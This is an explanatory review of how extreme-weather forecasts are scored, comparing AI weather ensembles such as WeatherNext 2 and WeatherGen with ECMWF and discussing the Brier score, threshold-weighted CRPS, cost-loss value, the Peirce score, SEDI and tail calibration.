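### Forecasting probabilities of record heat

A single forecast gives only one value, which can be either cautious or bold. An ensemble gives many possible outcomes, from which a user can estimate the chance of a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, co-written by Ferro, compares ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. It tests two Google DeepMind AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

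The study doesn't use SEDI, which needs yes/no forecasts. Its main score for whether an event happens is the Brier score. Thresholds run from the 90th percentile of the local climate in 1979–2017 up to the record. Three days ahead, the improvements over ECMWF's raw ensemble were:

| Forecast | Error over all temperatures | Brier score, 90th percentile | Brier score, records |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 23% | 24% |
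| WeatherGen | 17% | 16% | 21% |
| ECMWF after statistical correction | 14% | 11% | 14% |

The error in the first column is the continuous ranked probability score, which extends absolute error to probability forecasts. The three rows rank in the same order on the overall score and the extreme-event scores. The average of each AI system's ensemble also had a lower RMSE than the average of the raw ECMWF ensemble.

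Correcting ECMWF's ensemble for its past errors closed only part of the gap. For records, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was still about 12% lower than the corrected ensemble's. Bias in ECMWF's raw forecasts therefore does not fully explain the AI lead, although a more elaborate correction, such as weather services use, might narrow it further.

The study also reports a counterpart to frequency bias, the number of events that occurred divided by the number expected from the forecast probabilities. For records, this ratio was 1.48 for the raw ECMWF ensemble, which forecast too few, and 0.72 for the corrected ensemble, which forecast too many. WeatherNext 2's ratio was 0.97, close to the ideal of 1.

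Observed records exceeded every member of the ECMWF ensemble in 39–45% of cases, depending on the forecast range, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. For example, the record temperature in London on 19 July 2022 was above the whole ECMWF ensemble even in the forecast made 12 hours ahead. The AI systems, particularly WeatherGen, forecast a substantial chance of temperatures near the observed value.

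HRES forecasts too many heat records, while the ECMWF ensemble gives them too little probability. These results may differ because the two studies cover different forecast ranges and define records differently, one by month and the other by month and hour. A single run can also reach extremes that few ensemble members reach, and HRES was warmer than the ensemble average in more than 80% of the record cases.

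These results cover one variable, temperature, in one year, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble. Temperature extremes are among the easier ones to evaluate because temperature varies smoothly over large areas. The study does not show whether AI ensembles would also do better on extreme rain or tropical cyclones, for which there are far fewer cases.

### When the reference data disagree

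The list of records depends on the dataset used as the truth. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases are in both. If one dataset were a forecast of the other, its CSI would be 0.29. The datasets agree more about the heatwaves than this suggests, because many of the mismatches are between nearby places or similar days, which a score that requires an exact match counts as errors.

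The ranking depended on which dataset was used as the truth. Both AI systems beat the ECMWF ensemble at every threshold when scored against the operational analysis. Their lead shrank against ERA5, and ECMWF had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. In tests on 2020, an older version of GenCast trained on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern. It did worst against the operational analysis and clearly beat ECMWF against ERA5.

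Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both gridded datasets use some station readings. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than ECMWF's at three days and 19% better at three and a half days. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. All the systems missed more records at stations than on the grid, but ECMWF still missed the most. The station results make the AI lead on record heat considerably more convincing than either gridded dataset could alone.

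### Heavy rain

Rain is harder to forecast than temperature. It had the lowest SEDI of the three variables in *FuXi-Extreme*, and the most intense storms can fit between the points of a global model's grid. One approach is to let AI correct a physics-based forecast. *DPSformer* does this for ECMWF rainfall forecasts over southern China, using satellite estimates of rain as the truth. For more than 50 mm in six hours, its results for 2012 were:

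| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Gain in SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF forecast | 0.013 | 0.881 | 0.11 | – |
| Quantile mapping | 0.050 | 0.926 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| OBDice | 0.108 | 0.895 | 1.03 | 0.053 |
| SegFormer | 0.126 | 0.920 | 1.6 | 0.049 |
| WMSE-MS-SSIM | 0.170 | 0.932 | 2.5 | 0.066 |
| DPSformer | 0.220 | 0.911 | 2.5 | 0.117 |

The paper's main table omits the frequency bias, but readers can calculate it by dividing the hit rate by one minus the false-alarm ratio. DPSformer has the largest gain in SEDI, but it forecasts heavy rain about 23 times as often as the raw forecast does. For every 100 cases of heavy rain, it issues about 247 forecasts, of which 22 are right.

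The other rows help show how much of the gain is real. Quantile mapping, which only adjusts rainfall amounts to match their usual distribution, raised the frequency bias from 0.11 to 0.68 but barely changed SEDI, so forecasting heavy rain more often did not guarantee a better score. WMSE-MS-SSIM, another neural network, forecasts heavy rain as often as DPSformer but catches less of it, which is good evidence that DPSformer places the rain better. The comparison with OBDice is less clear, because OBDice forecasts about the right number of events, while DPSformer, as its developers acknowledge, forecasts too many. They write that this reduces missed events but causes more false alarms, a trade-off that forecasters would have to manage carefully.

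*PARDIG*, which Google researchers released in November 2026, estimates current or recent rainfall rather than forecasting it, but the researchers compare it with physics-based products. Its SEDI stays above 0.55 at rainfall rates up to 25 mm an hour, and the paper also reports frequency bias.

The model first estimates the probability of each rain rate from satellite images and weather data. It then reports rain above a given rate when the probability of that passes a cut-off. The researchers chose a separate cut-off for each rate, so that the model's rain rates would occur about as often as those measured by a radar in space. A 50% cut-off would give too little heavy rain, because heavy rain is seldom more likely than not. Choosing the cut-offs this way is a form of recalibration that doesn't use the ground radars and gauges in the test.

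Over the United States, PARDIG's CSI against ground radar was 0.37 at 4 mm an hour, compared with 0.10 for ERA5. At 25 mm an hour it was 0.12, while none of the competing products exceeded 0.03. With a frequency bias near 1, a CSI of 0.12 means that PARDIG detected only about a fifth of the most intense rain, so a product can have a SEDI above 0.55 and still miss most of it. PARDIG had both a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm ratio than the competing products at nearly all rain rates. Simply estimating heavy rain more often would not normally produce both.

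Better estimates of past rain can also improve forecasts, because AI models learn from them. WeatherNext 3, a newer Google forecasting model, makes two sets of rain forecasts, one learned from PARDIG and the other from IMERG, NASA's satellite product. Six hours ahead, the PARDIG-based forecasts had about 15% less error than the IMERG-based ones when both were compared with US radar. That figure averages all amounts of rain, so it does not measure how much the forecasts of downpours improved.

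### Air pollution

Dust storms and smoke cause short spikes in pollution that smooth forecasts underestimate. *Synergistic Neural Forecasting of Air Pollution with Stochastic Sampling* uses SEDI to test a remedy in its model, SynCast, which forecasts fine particles over the Middle East and North Africa. A diffusion model refines the forecast only where it already exceeds the local norm by a set amount. For particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, one day ahead, the refinement had these effects:

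| SynCast | RMSE (micrograms per cubic metre) | SEDI, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Without refinement | 5.656 | 0.698 |
| With refinement | 5.587 | 0.716 |

Both improvements are small, though the researchers call the one for extremes significant and the one in RMSE nominal. If the forecasts were recalibrated, the rise in SEDI would correspond to correctly forecasting about 56 in 100 extreme events instead of 54. Results for the other two particle sizes are similar.

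The paper reports that the refinement reduced the underestimate of the highest concentrations, so some of the gain in SEDI may come from predicting high pollution more often. Its main results don't include frequency bias. The forecasts were also scored against the output of a computer model, which may have the wrong amount of dust in the air. SynCast has a lower RMSE than Microsoft's Aurora, which can forecast pollution as well as weather. The paper gives no SEDI for Aurora, so it is unclear which would be better at warning a city of a dust storm.

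## Which other scores are proposed for extreme events?

SEDI applies only to yes/no forecasts. It doesn't measure how far a river rises above the threshold or account for the costs of false alarms and missed floods. Statisticians and meteorologists have proposed other scores that each address some of these weaknesses. Most require more from the forecaster, such as a full set of probabilities, or are harder to explain to forecast users.

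### Probabilities at one threshold

The Brier score judges a forecaster's probabilities directly. Ferro writes it for a threshold t as

BS = (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})²

Here F(t) is the forecast probability that the river stays at or below t, and y is the level it reaches. The term 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the river stays at or below t and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

A forecaster who correctly gives a 40% chance of a flood on one day in five and 2.5% on the other days has an average Brier score of 0.0675. Someone who says 10% every day gets 0.09. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the first score to the second, or 0.25. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a warning level.

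The penalty must square the difference between the probability and the outcome, because otherwise the best forecast for a 10% chance of flood would be 0%.

A forecaster who always states the base rate p gets an average Brier score of p(1 − p). This is 0.09 for a base rate of 10% and about 0.001 for a base rate of 0.1%, so a tiny Brier score for a very rare event is no sign of skill. Ferro recommends using skill scores to compare forecasts of different events, and warns that telling good forecasts from poor ones may take a lot of data.

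However, the skill score lacks SEDI's main advantage. When the probabilities are well calibrated, the score equals the average probability on flood days minus the average on other days (32.5% minus 7.5% in this example). Forecasters are seldom confident about very rare events, so this difference usually shrinks as the threshold rises.

Ensembles complicate scoring further because a system with 50 members can only give probabilities in steps of 2%. In Ferro's example, an event happens 1% of the time. An ensemble whose members forecast it with exactly the right frequency has an average Brier score of 0.0101, but one that never forecasts it gets a slightly better 0.0100. Subtracting z(1 − z)/(m − 1) from each day's score corrects this, where m is the number of members and z is the share that forecast the event. This "fair" version estimates the score that an infinitely large ensemble would have.

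### Every level above the threshold

The Brier score at 2.5 m treats a 3 m flood and a 5 m flood alike. To distinguish them, researchers can calculate it at every level and add up the results. That gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and including a weight w(z) for each level z gives the threshold-weighted version:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

To concentrate on floods, they set the weight to 1 above flood level and 0 below it.

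Suppose a river floods at 2.5 m. It reaches 5 m with probability 2% and 3 m with probability 8%, and otherwise stands at 1 m. One forecaster states these probabilities every day. A second gives the correct 10% chance of a flood but thinks the river can't rise above 3 m. A third, an alarmist, says a flood is certain, with an 80% chance of 3 m and a 20% chance of 5 m.

| Forecast | twCRPS, all days (m) | twCRPS, flood days only (m) |
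|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.0842 | 0.79 |
| Never above 3 m | 0.0850 | 0.81 |
| Flood certain | 0.5540 | 0.32 |

Over all days, the true probabilities score best. On flood days alone, the alarmist wins, which is the forecaster's dilemma again.

The weighted score avoids the dilemma because its weights apply to water levels instead of days. At each level, it is a Brier score for whether the river will exceed that level, and an honest probability gives the best expected score. An honest forecast therefore also gives the best expected sum of these scores when the weights are fixed in advance. Scoring only flood days removes the days on which a high probability would have worsened the alarmist's score. Gneiting notes that giving flood days extra weight also changes which forecast is best.

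Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that a score with zero weight below flood level stays proper, but a forecaster can say anything about ordinary water levels without affecting it. Using a small weight below flood level and a larger one above it solves this.

The threshold-weighted score needs a full probability distribution for every forecast. It is also hard to explain, since few people outside the field could say what a score of 0.084 m means. When two forecasters' scores are close, as in the top two rows of the table, it can take a lot of data to tell them apart. The forecaster who rules out 5 m floods would fall behind by two standard errors only after about 780 independent days, including about 16 such floods. If the river reached 5 m on one day in 1,000, that would take 44 years.

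### Single-value forecasts

Many agencies still issue a single number for tomorrow's river level or rainfall. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasize extremes when scoring such forecasts without running into the forecaster's dilemma. Taggart (2021) provides a way in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, by splitting the usual error into parts that each cover a different range of values.

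He first shows how easily forecasters can exploit a test that scores only selected cases. In his example, an agency compares an automated system with another whose operators see the automated forecast before issuing their own. The agency wants to test forecasts of heavy rain, meaning at least 20 mm in an hour. If it scores only the hours when that much rain fell, the operators would score best by forecasting as though heavy rain were certain.

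If the test scores hours when either the operators or the automated system forecast at least 20 mm, the operators can add an hour to the test by raising a lower forecast to 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat the automated forecast. Selecting hours by the automated forecast alone prevents this, but the system's developers can then cap its forecasts at 19.9 mm, which leaves no hours to compare.

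Taggart's alternative scores every case. For squared error above a level a, with forecast x and outcome y, the penalty is:

- 0 if both are below a
- (x − y)² if both are at or above a
- (y − a)² if only the outcome is at or above a
- (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y) if only the forecast is at or above a

For a river that floods at 2.5 m, this gives:

| Forecast (m) | Observed (m) | Contingency table | Penalty |
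|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.6 | miss | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 6.0 | miss | 12.25 |
| 2.6 | 6.0 | hit | 11.56 |
| 2.6 | 2.4 | false alarm | 0.03 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | false alarm | 1.75 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | miss | 0.25 |

The hit on the 6 m flood has almost as large a penalty as the miss, while a near miss costs almost nothing.

In the last two rows, the penalty for the false alarm is seven times the penalty for the miss. Taggart explains the penalty as the regret of many users, each of whom acts if the forecast exceeds a level of their own. When the forecast is 3 m and the river stays at 1 m, users with levels between 2.5 and 3 m act, although the river is at least 1.5 m below their levels. When the forecast is 1 m and the river reaches 3 m, the same users fail to act, but the river exceeds their levels by at most 0.5 m. This weighting may suit an investor whose losses grow with the size of the gap, but most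 towns would prefer a larger penalty for misses. The squared error that Biegert and colleagues weighted towards record heat, cold and wind has the same imbalance.

A town can use Taggart's quantile version instead:

penalty = (1{y < x} − α) × (max(x, a) − max(y, a))

With α = 0.95, this applies the 19-to-1 weighting for the 95th percentile only to the part of each error above flood level.

Taggart simulated 10,000 forecasts from two systems to show what the split can reveal. System A has smaller errors at low values, and System B at high values.

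| Squared error from | System A | System B | 95% interval for A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values | 4.14 | 4.02 | −0.12 to 0.36 |
| Values below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 | −2.16 to −1.92 |
| Values of 10 and above | 3.53 | 1.36 | 1.97 to 2.36 |

The systems differ clearly in the parts of the error, though not in the overall error. Taggart also compared two of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's systems on real forecasts of heavy rain in Sydney, one day ahead, and the results were less clear-cut. The system that did better on forecasts of the 90th percentile did worse on forecasts of the 25th, so which system was better depended on which feature of the distribution the Bureau had asked for.

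### What is a warning worth?

Unlike these scores, the cost-loss model includes a particular user's decision, in a very simple form. Suppose a shopkeeper can spend $1,000 on flood barriers to avoid $10,000 of damage. If the chance of a flood is q, doing nothing costs her q × $10,000 on average, so the barriers save her money on average when q is above 10%. In general, acting saves money on average when the probability of the event exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the avoidable loss.

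Relative economic value measures how much the forecasts save her:

value = (expense without forecasts − expense with forecasts) / (expense without forecasts − expense with perfect forecasts)

Without forecasts, she either protects the shop every day or never does, whichever is cheaper. For rare events that usually means never, and the value then depends on only three counts from the contingency table. With r = C/L, it is

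value = [a − r(a + b)] / [(a + c)(1 − r)]

The New South Wales rainfall forecasts that Taggart and colleagues compared show how the ranking depends on the user.

| Cost of acting as a share of avoidable loss | Value, automated | Value, official |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The official forecast is better for users whose ratio is below about 27%, and the automated one is better for those above that. A user at 40% would do slightly better by ignoring the official forecast than by using it. The official forecast has the higher SEDI whatever the user's ratio.

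Value is easy to explain, but calculating it requires C and L. A shopkeeper may know them, but a town that must weigh lives against the cost of an evacuation probably doesn't. The model also assumes that acting prevents the whole loss and that repeated false alarms don't change how people respond. One workaround for the missing figures is to plot value against every possible ratio of C to L, so that users can find their own ratio on the graph.

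When the ratio r equals the base rate, the value of the forecasts is exactly H − F, the Peirce score. The Peirce score is therefore the forecasts' value to one kind of user, who acts whenever the risk is higher than usual.

*Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (Ben Bouallègue, 2023) tests an index suited to such users. The index is the most extreme event whose forecast probability is above its normal frequency, expressed as a percentile of the local climate. Six days before the floods of July 2021 in Belgium and Germany, the index was high over western and central Europe, while ECMWF's established Extreme Forecast Index showed a weak signal or none. But the new index was also noisy and was high over a very large area, including the Atlantic. Over that whole summer, it took its highest values more often six days ahead than one day ahead. Acting on any above-normal risk gives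 people early notice, but many of them will prepare for extreme weather that doesn't reach them.

### The argument for the Peirce score alone

Ebert and Milne reviewed the yes/no scores for rare and severe events and concluded that only the Peirce score is adequate. They set three conditions:

- The score should allow for successes that come from chance.
- It should judge forecasts against events, and not events against forecasts.
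- It should penalise a missed disaster more than a false alarm.

Ebert and Milne take the idea behind the middle condition from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper with a list and a detective who writes down what the shopper buys may end up with identical lists. But if the list and the basket differ, the shopper has made a mistake in shopping, while the detective has made one in writing the list. They argue that forecasters are like the detective, because their job is to make forecasts that match the world.

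A measure of skill should therefore give the share of events, or of non-events, for which the forecaster issued a warning, as the hit rate and false-alarm rate do. Ebert and Milne reject the false-alarm ratio because it gives the share of warnings that were false. They also reject the F1 score and the critical success index, which mix the two approaches.

Their example of the last condition is two invented forecasters who each make six errors. The one who misses fewer events has a Peirce score of 0.82 and the other has 0.50, but both have a Heidke score of 0.62.

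Ebert and Milne's review does not list the EDI or SEDI, so it contains no argument against either. SEDI gives random forecasts a score of zero and depends only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so it meets the conditions on chance and direction. It also ranks the two forecasters as Ebert and Milne would, with scores of 0.94 and 0.82.

SEDI can penalise a false alarm more than a miss, though. Suppose a forecaster catches 50 of 100 floods in 10,000 days and raises one false alarm. Another false alarm would lower her SEDI by 0.009, while another missed flood would lower it by 0.004. Under the Peirce score, the missed flood would always lower her score 99 times as much as the false alarm.

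That fixed ratio is the weak point of the Peirce score. A miss counts (1 − p)/p times as much as a false alarm, where p is the event's frequency, so the ratio depends on the climate and not on how much harm either error does. It also depends on the size of the forecast area. If avalanches occur somewhere in a region on one day in ten, a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm. If the region is divided into smaller areas where they occur on one day in 100, the ratio becomes 99. Ebert and Milne discuss the choice of area as a separate problem, which they call the "scope challenge", and accept that the Peirce weighting would be a liability for severe events that are common.

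Those who penalise misses more than false alarms argue that misses do more harm. That argument concerns the usefulness of forecasts, although they say they are judging only quality. If harm counts, it seems better to let users state their own costs, as the cost-loss model does.

The Peirce score has some advantages over SEDI. It is simply the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, and it remains defined when a cell in the contingency table is empty. It works well for comparing two systems on the same event if a very low warning level is acceptable. SEDI is better for testing whether skill persists as the threshold rises, because the Peirce score usually falls towards zero even when skill persists.

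### What no average score can reveal

Engineers who design dams and levees care about floods larger than any on record, so they need to know how quickly the probability falls as floods become more extreme. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper score can reliably distinguish a forecast that gets this rate right from one that gets it wrong.

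Their proof mixes the true distribution with a small share λ of another distribution that has a much heavier tail. The mixture has the wrong tail however small λ is. But its expected score is worse than that of the truth by at most

λ / (1 − λ) × K

where K is a number that doesn't depend on λ. By making λ small enough, one can bring the score as close to the best possible as one likes.

For example, suppose the chance that a flood causes more than z million dollars of damage is e^(−z), and a forecaster mixes in 0.1% of a distribution in which that chance is 1/(1 + z)². The expected CRPS is 0.5 for the true distribution and only 0.00000003 higher for the mixture. But the mixture overstates the chance of damage above $20 million by a factor of about 1,100. No realistic record would be long enough to detect the difference in score, yet an insurer who relied on the forecast would be badly misled.

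The result holds for every proper score, so it also applies to scores weighted towards extremes, such as the threshold-weighted CRPS. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that it still applies when several scores are used together. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on AI models that predict whole distributions, gives the same warning about the scores it uses.

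Brehmer and Strokorb also show that for certain tail properties, no score is best on average for a forecaster who states the property correctly. One is η, which measures how strongly two quantities are linked at the extremes and determines the value that SEDI approaches for very rare events. The theorem doesn't apply directly to SEDI, because SEDI is not an average of daily scores. But inferring forecast performance at the 99.99th percentile from a SEDI calculated at the 98th still requires an assumption about how performance at the two levels is related.

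Despite this result, researchers can still score forecasts of slightly less extreme quantities. One is a high quantile, such as the level that a river exceeds on one day in 100. Another is the average level beyond that quantile, if the forecaster states both the quantile and the average.

### Checking the tail directly

Allen and colleagues propose supplementing scores with a check on whether forecasts of extremes can be taken at face value. They call this tail calibration, and it has two parts. The check on occurrence divides the number of events by the sum of the forecast probabilities, which should give about 1. The check on severity uses only the days on which the river exceeded the threshold t, and calculates for each

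u = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

For each flood, u is the share of the forecast's flood levels that lie below the level the river reached. If the forecasts are right, the values of u should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster expects floods to exceed the threshold by 0.5 m on average, but they exceed it by 1 m on average, with an exponential distribution in both cases. Then 71% of floods will be above her forecast median instead of 50%, which shows that the tail of her forecast is too light.

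The severity check uses only the days when a flood occurred, so on its own it would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who called a flood certain every day could pass it but would fail the occurrence check, so Allen and colleagues require both.

They used the method to compare two statistical corrections of ECMWF's ensemble, using one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The corrections differed mainly in the shape of the distribution they assumed. The version with a logistic distribution would have been chosen by CRPS, which was about 1% better than for the version with a generalized extreme value distribution. But the logistic version was worse for heavy rain because its tail was much too light, while the plots for the other version looked well calibrated.

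The formal tests gave less clear results than the plots. At 10 and 15 mm, the logistic version failed on both occurrence and severity. The extreme-value version failed on severity at 5 and 10 mm, but at 15 mm it passed on severity and was borderline on occurrence. The tests also treat neighbouring stations as independent, which makes them reject forecasts too easily. Only about 400 of the 81,548 cases were above 15 mm, so even a data set this large provides little evidence about exceptional rain.

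A forecast can have good tail calibration without skill. For example, a forecast that gave the long-term climate distribution every day would pass both checks but contain no information specific to tomorrow's weather. The checks can identify a forecast that would mislead an engineer, but choosing between two forecasts that pass still requires a score.

Developers can also build the check into training, as Wessel and colleagues did for forecasts of wind speed at 124 weather stations in and around the UK. None of their three types of model was calibrated for winds above 12.5 metres a second, roughly the top 2.5%, when they trained it on the CRPS alone. They then added different terms to the loss of the simplest model:

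| Change from training on CRPS alone | Penalty for poor tail calibration | Added threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Tail calibration | 65% better | 45% better |
| Overall calibration | 187% worse | 14% worse |
| CRPS | 4.8% worse | 0.1% worse |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 1.2% worse | 0.1% better |

The direct penalty improved tail calibration most, but it made the forecasts worse by every other measure in the table, including the score for strong winds. Adding the threshold-weighted score achieved about two-thirds of that improvement and made the average forecast only slightly worse, so it looks like the better choice for most users.
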